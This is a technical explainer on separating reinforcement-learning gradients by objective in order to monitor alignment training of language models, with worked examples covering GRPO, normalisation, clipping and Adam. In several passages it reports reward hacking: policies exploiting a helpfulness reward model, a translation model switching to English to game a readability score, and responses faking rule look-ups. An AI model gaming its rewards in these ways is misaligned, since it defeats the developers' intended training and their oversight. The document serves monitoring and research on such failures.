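# Separating gradients by objective to monitor alignment training

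## Training one model on several rewards

Developers of large language models usually train them for several aims. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further to give useful answers, decline dangerous requests, and avoid inventing facts. Each aim often has its own reward, but all the rewards change the same model, and developers usually add them up and train on the total. Separating gradients by objective means computing the change that each reward alone would make to the model at a given step, and comparing those changes. An *objective* here is any one reward, or any extra term that developers add to keep training stable. Whether the comparison is worth doing depends on what developers can learn without it.

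A language model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion of them. Training uses a *loss*, a number that is low when the model does well on the current batch of data. The *gradient* of the loss has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss, and training repeats this many thousands of times. When the goal is to maximise a reward, the step follows the reward's gradient instead. A gradient is a direction in a space with one dimension per parameter, so two gradients can point in the same direction, at right angles to each other, or in opposite directions.

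### From sampled responses to an update

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training data. At each step the developer draws a batch of prompts, samples several responses to each from the model, and scores them. A response's *advantage* is how much better it scored than the baseline for its prompt. The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, the *policy*, and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, with $\theta$ for the parameters. If $J$ is the expected reward, its gradient is

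$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is a number that scales or reverses that direction. Rewards enter the formula only through $A$.

Two algorithms dominate in practice. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional value network to predict the reward, and uses the prediction as the baseline. It also clips: once an update has moved a token's probability too far from its old value, typically by more than 20 per cent, pushing it further in that direction earns nothing. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and lets the group serve as its own baseline:

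$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ is the average reward in its group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and the lone failure gets −1.73. Had all four earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would teach the model almost nothing, a point that *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) makes about groups in which every answer is sycophantic or every answer is correct.

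The training report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives figures for a run of this kind. Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, or 512 scored responses per update. The report is nearly two years old and stronger models have since overtaken R1, but it describes its reward terms in unusual detail, which makes it a good running example.

### Where the rewards come from

The simplest source of reward is a rule check, a short program that inspects the response. DeepSeek used rule checks to compare final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and to run submitted code against test cases. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the prescribed tags.

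No program can check whether advice is useful or a reply is harmful, so developers often train a *reward model*, a network that takes a response as input and outputs a score. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness and one for safety. The company built the helpfulness data from 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order to cancel any preference for the first position. The safety data consisted of 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary shown to the user, while the safety model also scores the reasoning.

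A further option is a *grader*, a general language model that receives instructions or a rubric and returns a judgement. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a newer Chinese model, combines rules, reward models and graders, and describes the weaknesses of each. Rules are precise but cover only what someone can write down. Reward models give steady scores efficiently, but a policy can more easily exploit their superficial preferences. Graders are harder to exploit this way, but their scores are noisier. DeepSeek had earlier avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs.

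Honesty, usually grouped with helpfulness and harmlessness, rarely has a reward under its own name, and the DeepSeek report lists none. GLM-5's developers place factual errors and hallucinations under "foundational correctness", alongside clumsy language and failures to follow instructions. *Pressure, What Pressure?*, by contrast, divides resistance to flattery into several rewards, including one for holding a position under pressure and one for following the evidence in the prompt. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a grader checks for responses that pretend to have looked up a safety rule, and any response it catches gets a total reward of zero, whatever its other scores. Because this penalty overrides the other scores instead of adding to them, its share of the total reward can't be cleanly separated.

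### Adding the rewards up

Most training runs combine their rewards by a *weighted sum*, $R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) rewards a model for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and one of its baselines uses fixed weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) weights a grader's rubric score and a rule check nine to one, and includes the rule check to keep the model from exploiting the grader. R1's last stage of reinforcement learning added a reasoning reward, a general reward and a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the target language, without weighting them. GRPO computes its advantages from such a total, but *REFLECTOR* (2026) adopts a variant that normalises each reward separately before adding them.

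For the DeepSeek sum, every general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the responses to it. No response received both scores, so helpfulness and safety were combined only through successive updates to the same parameters.

Training a model on one reward can make it worse at what that reward does not measure. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that initially scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness on one of the paper's two datasets. Training on helpfulness alone raised the helpfulness score to 9.52 but lowered the harmlessness score to −11.77, and the share of harmless responses fell from 69 to 39 per cent. Training on harmlessness alone made over 99 per cent of responses harmless but lowered the helpfulness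 score to −7.21. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which uses a judge model for its safety reward, reports a milder version of this effect. All 15 checkpoints from safety-only training of a Llama model lost to the starting model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding a helpfulness reward fixed this for the Llama model, which won 59 and 53 per cent of comparisons in two runs, but not for a Qwen model, which remained below its starting point.

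Besides rewards, the training signal usually contains *auxiliary losses*, terms that keep training stable or efficient. Written out in full, a typical loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -J_{\text{clip}} + \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - c_H H(\pi_\theta) + c_V \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}},$$

where $J_{\text{clip}}$ is the clipped reward term and the coefficients $\beta$, $c_H$ and $c_V$ set the strength of the others. The *KL penalty* charges the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the one training started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The *entropy bonus* $H$ favours a policy that keeps several continuations plausible, which preserves variety among the samples. The *value loss* trains PPO's value network, and it pulls on the policy too if the two share parameters.

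Some runs leave out some of these terms. GRPO needs no value loss, and DeepSeek's published objective has a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 but no entropy bonus. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy drifted more than how far it drifted in total. A KL curve measured against that moving reference would drop to zero at each replacement. Measuring the distance from the starting model requires keeping a copy of it.

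### What developers watch

Standard training software already logs many metrics. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, lists reward, KL, clipping and response length as the main ones for reinforcement learning, and gives rules of thumb for when to worry about each. The table adds the other common ones.

| Signal | What it measures | Typical sign of trouble |
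|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Average combined reward in the batch | Early plateau, or a climb without limit |
| Curve for each reward | Average of one reward term | One term falls while the total rises |
| KL | Drift from the reference model | Unbounded growth; near zero, the policy is hardly changing |
| Entropy | Variety in the policy's next-token choices | Collapse towards one stock answer |
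| Clip fraction | Share of tokens at which clipping takes effect | Above about 30 per cent, steps are too large |
| Response length | Average number of tokens | A shift of more than about 30 per cent from the level before training |
| Gradient norm | Length of the whole gradient | Sudden spikes |
| Held-out evaluations | Performance on prompts kept out of training | Decline while training reward rises |

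"Reward" can mean different things on different training dashboards. PPO software often subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before reporting an overall figure, whereas GRPO software logs the KL separately.

Response length belongs in such a list because it changes early and in both directions. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with and without a reward for staying near the length of a reference answer. Without that reward, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 67.0 with answers averaging 149 tokens. With it, the model scored 48.6 with answers averaging 97 tokens, almost exactly the reference length, so much of the apparent gain came with longer answers. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a reward for factual grounding alone made responses shrink sharply within a few steps, since a short answer has few sentences that could lack support.

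Held-out evaluations differ in how much they depend on the training reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, plots training reward, response length and, every five steps, a reward-model score on prompts from a separate benchmark. The separate prompts show whether improvements carry over to new prompts, but if the same reward model scores both sets, a flaw in it can raise both curves. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) instead reports benchmark performance throughout training, which takes more compute but depends less on the reward.

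Total reward and the gradient norm are *aggregate signals*, measured after the objectives have been combined. Plotting each reward separately already gives a partial decomposition of training. It takes almost no extra computation, because the software has to compute every reward before adding them. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which studies models that write peer reviews and rebuttals, the rewards for correct format and tool use reached their ceiling within about 100 steps, while the reward for avoiding hallucination rose slowly over the whole run. The total alone would not have shown this difference. Developers can also plot rewards they do not train on. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model learned from a proxy reward based on surface features of its answers, and the software logged a second, more accurate reward at zero weight so that it would not affect the update.

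Such curves also show *interference*, where one objective gets worse while the combined reward rises. They can't reveal a decline in a quality that no reward measures correctly, which is the failure that worries developers most.

*Reward hacking* is earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. DeepSeek observed this with its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The held-out Codeforces test revealed the problem, which the helpfulness reward curve alone would not have shown. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards in only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning.

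*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the model, gives benchmark scores before and after that stage. AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6, but accuracy on C-SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese, fell from 66.9 to 63.7. The safety reward may have taught the model to decline some of those questions, the helpfulness reward may have favoured polish over facts, or the language reward may have had some side effect. Before-and-after scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. Neither can a curve for each reward, because it would show only whether that reward rose or fell under the joint update, not which reward caused the change. The direct test is to train again with one reward removed, which would take some fraction of the 41,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for R1.

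Computing a separate gradient for each objective might offer a shortcut, because it measures how each objective would change the model's parameters before the gradients are combined and before the model's behaviour changes. But careful developers already have training curves and held-out tests, which take little compute, so separate gradients are useful only if they show something these do not.

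## Splitting an update into one gradient per objective

In the simplest kind of training run, splitting the update takes two lines of algebra and no approximation. Suppose the run adds its rewards by a weighted sum and uses the average total reward of a prompt's responses as the baseline. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the advantage of response $i$ comes apart by objective:

$$A_i = R_i - \bar R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k).$$

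Write $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the *response gradient*, the direction that makes response $i$ more likely. Averaging over the $N$ responses in the batch gives the whole update:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} A_i\, s_i = \sum_{k} w_k\, g_k, \qquad g_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)\, s_i.$$

Here $g_k$ is the *per-objective gradient*, the direction in which objective $k$ alone would move the model at this step. Lu and colleagues, who adjust reward weights during training, use the same identity.

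Every per-objective gradient combines the same $N$ response gradients, and only the weights differ between objectives. Each response's weight is its centred reward, which is its reward minus the average reward for the prompt. If a reward gives every response to a prompt the same score, that prompt contributes nothing to the objective's gradient. A safety gradient of zero may therefore mean only that all the sampled responses were equally safe or equally unsafe. Two rewards whose scores differ by a constant have identical gradients.

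Real training algorithms add steps to this formula. The split still works if a step scales a response, a token or the whole update by the same factor for every objective, as long as the developer uses the factor from the actual update. It needs more care when an algorithm treats each reward differently or combines rewards other than by adding them.

### Four responses to one prompt

In an invented example, a model samples four responses to a prompt on the edge of what it should answer. The first response answers in full, including dangerous details, the middle two hedge, and the last refuses. Helpfulness and harmlessness both have a weight of 1.

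| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Centred helpfulness | Centred harmlessness | Centred sum | GRPO advantage | Normalised separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.41 | −0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |

Before any normalisation, the helpfulness gradient is $(0.5s_1 + 0.3s_2 - 0.3s_3 - 0.5s_4)/4$ and the harmlessness gradient is $(-0.5s_1 + 0.5s_4)/4$. Their sum is $0.3(s_2 - s_3)/4$. The dangerous answer and the refusal have the largest coefficients in both gradients, but these have opposite signs and cancel. The norm of the whole gradient therefore reflects only the milder preference for response 2 over response 3.

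### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which is 0.212 here. The split stays exact if every objective uses this same divisor. Helpfulness then contributes 2.36, 1.41, −1.41 and −2.36, harmlessness contributes −2.36, 0, 0 and 2.36, and the two add up to the GRPO column. Running GRPO on helpfulness alone would instead divide by the standard deviation of the helpfulness scores, 0.412, and give 1.21, 0.73, −0.73 and −1.21. Adding these to the values from running GRPO on harmlessness alone does not give the GRPO update for the total reward.

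The shared divisor ties the objectives together because it depends on all the rewards. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) write it in *CorrGRPO* as the square root of the sum of all the variances and covariances among the rewards, so rewards that move in opposite directions shrink it. Helpfulness therefore contributes nearly twice as much to this update as it would if GRPO trained on it alone. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that when two rewards oppose each other almost exactly, the divisor approaches zero and small amounts of noise turn into large advantages.

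Two related methods replace the shared divisor: MO-GRPO, from Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, and GDPO, from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*. Both divide each centred reward by its own spread within the group, $\sigma_k$, before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

MO-GRPO sets every weight to 1. GDPO allows other weights and then rescales the result by one number for the whole batch, so the update can still be split by objective. Both methods change the advantages, and the training software then computes a single gradient as before, rather than one per objective.

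For the four responses, separate normalisation produces a different update. It mildly discourages the dangerous answer and mildly reinforces the refusal, because the harmlessness scores have the smaller spread (0.354 against 0.412), so one point of harmlessness counts for 17 per cent more than one point of helpfulness. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive the objective that GDPO follows in general, treating the normalising statistics as constants:

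$$J = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r_k\,]\right].$$

The effective weight of reward $k$ is therefore $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, which changes from prompt to prompt. A GDPO update still splits exactly into one gradient per objective, but only with these weights. For yes-or-no rewards and groups of four, the spread $\sigma_k(x)$ hardly varies when it isn't zero, so the change in weights between prompts matters mostly for continuous scores.

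*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) attributes the difference between joint and separate normalisation to the covariances that separate normalisation leaves out. It argues that these covariances are usually small for format and accuracy rewards. The two updates can still differ when the covariances are small, because separate normalisation also puts rewards with different spreads on the same scale.

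### What separate normalisation achieves

MO-GRPO was designed to even out the rewards' influence in this way. Ichihara and colleagues prove that under GRPO, a reward's correlation with the advantage grows with its share of the total variation. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the one that varies more. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

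They tested this on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to answer in English, which scored as readable because it contains no difficult Japanese words. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A judge model preferred the MO-GRPO translations to the original model's 69 per cent of the time, and preferred the GRPO translations to the original's 36 per cent of the time.

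Some of this benefit came from compensating for a badly designed reward. In the Chinese version of the experiment, 69 per cent of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, against 6 per cent with MO-GRPO. Once the researchers added a penalty for the wrong language, the figures fell to 1.2 and 0.6 per cent, and the two models' win rates, as scored by the judge, came within three points of each other. Scaling the rewards with fixed means and spreads, estimated in advance from other data, also prevented the hacking. This suggests that sensible reward scales matter more than recomputing them for every group. Fixed scales are also convenient for monitoring, because each objective keeps the same effective weight throughout training.

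In another test, a reward model that favours long answers competed with a reward for staying near a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed a Llama model, whose reward-model score moved from 5.26 to 5.28. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two opposed goals, though it also means the model learned very little from the run.

Liu and colleagues address a different problem, which is that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose a prompt has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns nothing, GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the other earns one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, makes the advantages twice as large when the other response earns both. Across five runs of training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct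 formatting, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates more combinations of rewards, but models trained that way never learned the format.

In mathematics, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was mostly that it lost less accuracy during training. A small DeepSeek-R1 model solved 29.8 per cent of problems from the AIME competition before training. After training to answer accurately and within a length limit, it solved 23.1 per cent with GRPO and 29.4 per cent with GDPO. The share of answers over the limit fell from 91.5 per cent to 10.8 per cent with GRPO and 6.5 per cent with GDPO.

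Normalising rewards separately can't recover everything that adding them hides. Suppose three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another. Each response totals 1, so GRPO gives all of them an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case in which GDPO would give non-zero advantages. The two per-objective gradients still exist and point in exactly opposite directions.

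Hu and colleagues keep a single divisor but build it from correlations instead of covariances, so that a reward on a large numerical scale can't dominate it. For the four responses, this gives advantages of 0, 0.56, −0.56 and 0. Trained this way, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved 24.1 per cent of held-out LeetCode problems, against 15.8 per cent with GRPO and 16.2 per cent with GDPO. Because all objectives again share one divisor, the update splits as it does under GRPO.

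Other adjustments can even reverse an objective. Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the correlations between rewards before adding them, so that variation shared by several rewards would not be counted several times. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, this gives the reward with the smaller weight a negative effective weight once the correlation passes 0.55. In one mathematics run, the accuracy and format rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, and the weights on the normalised rewards became 2.94 and −2.01. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. This reversal is not visible in the configured weight of 0.3, but it is visible in the effective weight, which can be calculated before the update and without gradients.

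### Clipping after the first step

Clipping depends on the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled the response. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the split is exact. Olaleye and colleagues make only one update per batch, so their split is always exact. Lu and colleagues instead set the clip range to 100, which in practice turns clipping off, and found that training improved. Many other runs make several updates per batch. In the helpfulness and safety experiments in *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide each batch of 512 into minibatches of 128, so three of every four updates come after the policy has changed.

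*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives the rule for which tokens still contribute to those later updates. A token stops contributing if its advantage is positive and $\rho$ has risen above $1+\varepsilon$, or if its advantage is negative and $\rho$ has fallen below $1-\varepsilon$. The rule uses the combined advantage, so it produces a single mask marking the tokens that still contribute. Multiplying every objective's contribution by this mask and by $\rho$ reproduces the actual update exactly.

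Clipping each objective by the sign of its own advantage can give a different total from using a shared mask. Suppose a token in response 1 has become 30 per cent more probable since sampling, the clip range is 20 per cent, and the rewards are normalised separately. The combined advantage is −0.20, so the shared mask does not clip the token. Helpfulness then contributes $1.21 \times 1.3 = 1.58$ and harmlessness contributes $-1.41 \times 1.3 = -1.84$, for a total of −0.26. With separate clipping, helpfulness contributes nothing because its advantage is positive and the ratio is above the limit. The total becomes −1.84, which is about seven times as large.

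Fang and colleagues deliberately use separate clipping. Their method, ORPG, computes a true gradient for each reward and modifies these gradients before adding them, so it has no ordinary update to reproduce. A developer who wants to monitor an existing run should use the shared mask.

Applying the shared mask gives each objective's contribution to the update, but an objective trained alone would have had a different mask. This difference matters more when clipping removes more of the gradient. Lu and Jiang prove, for small steps of an idealised optimiser, that an objective is still expected to improve if clipping removes little enough. The distortion grows when many tokens leave the clip range, especially tokens with large advantages.

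### Gates and separate prompts

Some rewards are *gated*, meaning they count only if another condition holds. Liu and colleagues gated the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. They did this because lowering the reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. With the gate, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, and its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

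A gated reward is still a separate term in the total, so the algebra is unchanged, but the term no longer depends on length alone. Consider four answers: correct and short, correct and long, wrong and short, wrong and long. The plain length reward scores them 1, 0, 1, 0. The gated one scores them 1, 0, 0, 0, or 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 after centring. Its gradient therefore gives a short wrong answer the same negative weight as a long correct one. If this "length" gradient agrees with the accuracy gradient, much of the agreement comes from the gate.

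A developer can record a veto, like the penalty for faked rule look-ups in the previous section, as a term equal to minus the sum of the other rewards whenever the check fires. The total is then a sum of terms, but the size of the penalty depends on the other rewards, so a response that would have earned 0.9 loses more than one that would have earned 0.1. For a smooth non-linear formula, the developer can use the rate at which the total changes with each reward as that reward's weight. This split is accurate only for responses whose scores are close to those at which the developer measured the rates.

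When objectives have their own prompts, as helpfulness and safety did in DeepSeek's run, the split follows the data. If $N_h$ of the $N$ responses belong to helpfulness prompts and $N_s$ to safety prompts, the reward part of the update is

$$g = \frac{N_h}{N}\, g_h + \frac{N_s}{N}\, g_s,$$

where each gradient averages over its own responses. Comparing them is less straightforward than in the four-response example, since they differ in their text as well as their rewards. A helpfulness gradient from cooking questions might be nearly at right angles to a safety gradient from questions about weapons simply because the topics have little in common. Scoring both sets of responses with both reward models would help to distinguish the two explanations. The extra gradients would not be part of the actual update, but they would show what each reward favours on the same text.

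Objectives can also apply to different parts of one response. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides a response into blocks, such as a solution followed by a statement of confidence, and uses each objective's advantage only for the tokens in its block. The per-objective gradients still add up exactly to the total, but again they cover different text.

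### KL, entropy and value losses

The gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients, so any auxiliary loss that the software adds separately has its own gradient. For the KL penalty, this gradient has a familiar form:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

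The penalty's gradient is a policy gradient with the log ratio in place of the advantage, and the loss multiplies it by $\beta$. It discourages responses that have become more likely than under the reference model. When the policy and the reference are identical, the log ratio is zero and so is the gradient. The penalty therefore adds nothing to the update at the start of training, or just after a developer resets the reference model, as DeepSeek did.

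Fang and colleagues compute the gradient of their drift penalty separately and add it once, after combining the reward gradients. Monitoring should do the same, because copying the penalty into every objective's loss would count it several times and make the objectives look more alike than they are. In PPO software that subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, the penalty goes through the same baseline and normalisation as the rewards, so a developer should treat it as a separate reward. The entropy bonus usually enters the loss directly, and its gradient is $c_H \nabla_\theta H$.

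The value loss also needs its own gradient if the value network shares parameters with the policy. PPO's learned baseline predicts only the total reward, so it can't serve as a separate baseline for each objective. A value network with one output per reward would solve this. Without one, a developer can subtract each reward's batch average and record the difference from PPO's advantage as a remainder. A baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so the remainder averages to zero over many fresh samples, but it may be large in a single batch.

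### From the gradient to the parameter change

Most training runs don't apply the gradient directly. They use Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each parameter: a *first moment* $m$ of recent gradients and a *second moment* $v$ of their squares. With $g_t$ now standing for the gradient of the loss,

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}), \qquad \Delta\theta_t = -\alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

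where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the hats mark a correction for the averages' starting at zero. The first moment is linear in the gradient, so it splits: a developer can keep one first moment per objective, and together they add up to $m_t$. The second moment doesn't split, because squaring a sum creates products of different objectives' gradients. The remedy is to divide every objective's first moment by the same $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, taken from the actual run. The contributions then add up to the actual step.

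Suppose that for one parameter the helpfulness gradient is constant at 1.0 and the harmlessness gradient at −0.9. Adam divides their total, 0.1, by the square root of its second moment (the running average of the squared total), which is also 0.1. The parameter therefore moves by one learning rate per step, as fast as Adam normally allows. Dividing each objective's gradient by the square root of this shared second moment attributes a movement of 10 learning rates to helpfulness and 9 in the opposite direction to harmlessness. Giving each objective its own Adam optimiser would instead scale the gradients to 1 and −1, which would cancel and wrongly show no movement.

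*Efficient Training of Multi-task Neural Solver for Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) uses a shared second moment in this way to trace Adam's updates back to individual tasks. *AdaTask* (2022) keeps both moments separate for each task, to stop one task from dominating the learning rate. This changes training, so its numbers would not describe an ordinary run. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that with separate optimisers, scaling one task's gradients has almost no effect, because Adam divides the scale out. A developer who splits a run with separate optimisers would therefore also lose the effect of the reward weights.

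The first moment also includes gradients from earlier batches. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, gradients at least ten steps old make up about a third of the weight in the current step. An objective that has no gradient in the current batch can therefore still move the model. If a developer starts tracking in the middle of a run, the separate first moments lack the gradients from before tracking began, but after 44 steps less than 1 per cent of those gradients' original weight remains.

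Gradient-norm clipping comes before Adam and is easier to handle. If the whole gradient is longer than a set limit, the software shrinks it to that length, and every objective's gradient should shrink by the same factor. Clipping each one separately would alter their balance. With a limit of 1, for example, gradients of length 3 and 0.5 would become 1 and 0.5, changing their ratio from 6:1 to 2:1. The common variant AdamW also moves all parameters slightly towards zero at each step. This *weight decay* belongs to no objective, so it needs a separate entry for the parts to add up to the whole change.

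A developer can compare the objectives' raw gradients or their shares of the Adam step. The two comparisons may disagree because Adam rescales each parameter differently, which changes the angles between vectors. Raw gradients show which direction would increase each reward on the current batch, while the Adam shares show how each objective moved the parameters.

### Choosing the terms

All of this takes the list of objectives as given. A split can be exact and still uninformative if the rewards don't measure distinct things. ArmoRM, an open reward model, outputs 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness, safety and honesty, and combines them with weights that depend only on the prompt. Those weights are constant across a group of responses to the same prompt, so its reward would split into 19 gradients, one per score.

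An informal audit of ArmoRM suggests that many of those gradients would be near-copies of each other. Across 1,600 responses, the rank correlation was 0.86 between the safety and honesty scores and 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness. Of the 171 pairs of scores, 25 had correlations above 0.7 in absolute value. If the centred safety and honesty scores are nearly proportional, their gradients are too, so agreement between those gradients adds nothing to what the scores already showed.

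A gradient labelled "helpfulness" is the gradient of a helpfulness score, which may not track helpfulness itself. On pairs of responses that differed mainly in verbosity, the verbosity score identified the more verbose one 95 per cent of the time. But on pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety score identified the more helpful response slightly more often than the helpfulness score did, 71 against 67 per cent. On 800 pairs from a widely used set of human preferences, in which many qualities vary at once, the helpfulness score ranked the response that people had chosen higher only 43 per cent of the time.

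The audit's correlations are of limited use here because they pool responses to different prompts, whereas centring removes the differences between prompts. Two scores could rise and fall together because some prompts are riskier than others, yet rank the responses to any one prompt quite differently. The correlation between centred rewards within groups is the relevant figure, and a developer can calculate it from the logged scores before computing any gradients.

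When that correlation is close to 1, merging the rewards into one objective loses little. The code-writing rewards of Hu and colleagues are a natural candidate for merging. A program earns separate rewards for valid syntax, compiling, running without errors and passing every test, and each requires the one before it, so the four gradients would largely agree. A single correctness gradient alongside one for speed would be easier to interpret. The speed gradient would still partly reflect correctness, because only programs that pass every test can earn the speed reward.

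## Measuring agreement and conflict between objectives

Two gradients can differ in direction, length or both, so comparing them takes more than one measure. Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters and that, with the reward weights included, the gradient is $g_h = (3, 0)$ for helpfulness and $g_s = (-1, 1)$ for harmlessness. The ordinary update then follows their sum, $g = (2, 1)$.

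| Measure | Formula | What it shows | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | $\langle g_h, g_s\rangle$ | How fast a step along one gradient changes the other objective | −3 |
| Cosine | $\langle g_h, g_s\rangle / (\lVert g_h\rVert \lVert g_s\rVert)$ | Agreement in direction, whatever the lengths | −0.71 |
| Ratio of norms | $\lVert g_h\rVert / \lVert g_s\rVert$ | Whether one objective dominates | 2.12 |
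| Inner product with the update | $\langle g_k, g\rangle$ | Whether objective $k$ rises | +6 and −1 |
| Length of the shortest combination | $\min_\lambda \lVert \sum_k \lambda_k g_k \rVert$ | Whether some step would raise every objective | 0.73 |

The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 0) and (−1, 1), it is 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −3. Dividing the inner product by both gradients' lengths gives the cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. Doubling a reward's weight doubles its gradient's inner products with other gradients but leaves the cosines unchanged. *Gradient conflict* means that the inner product, and therefore the cosine, is negative.

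### Which objectives the update improves

Conflict alone does not mean that training makes an objective worse. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, objective $k$ changes by about $\langle g_k, \Delta\theta\rangle$. Along (2, 1), helpfulness rises at a rate of 6 and harmlessness falls at a rate of 1. The figure for harmlessness has two parts:

$$\langle g_s, g_h + g_s\rangle = \langle g_s, g_h\rangle + \lVert g_s\rVert^2 = -3 + 2.$$

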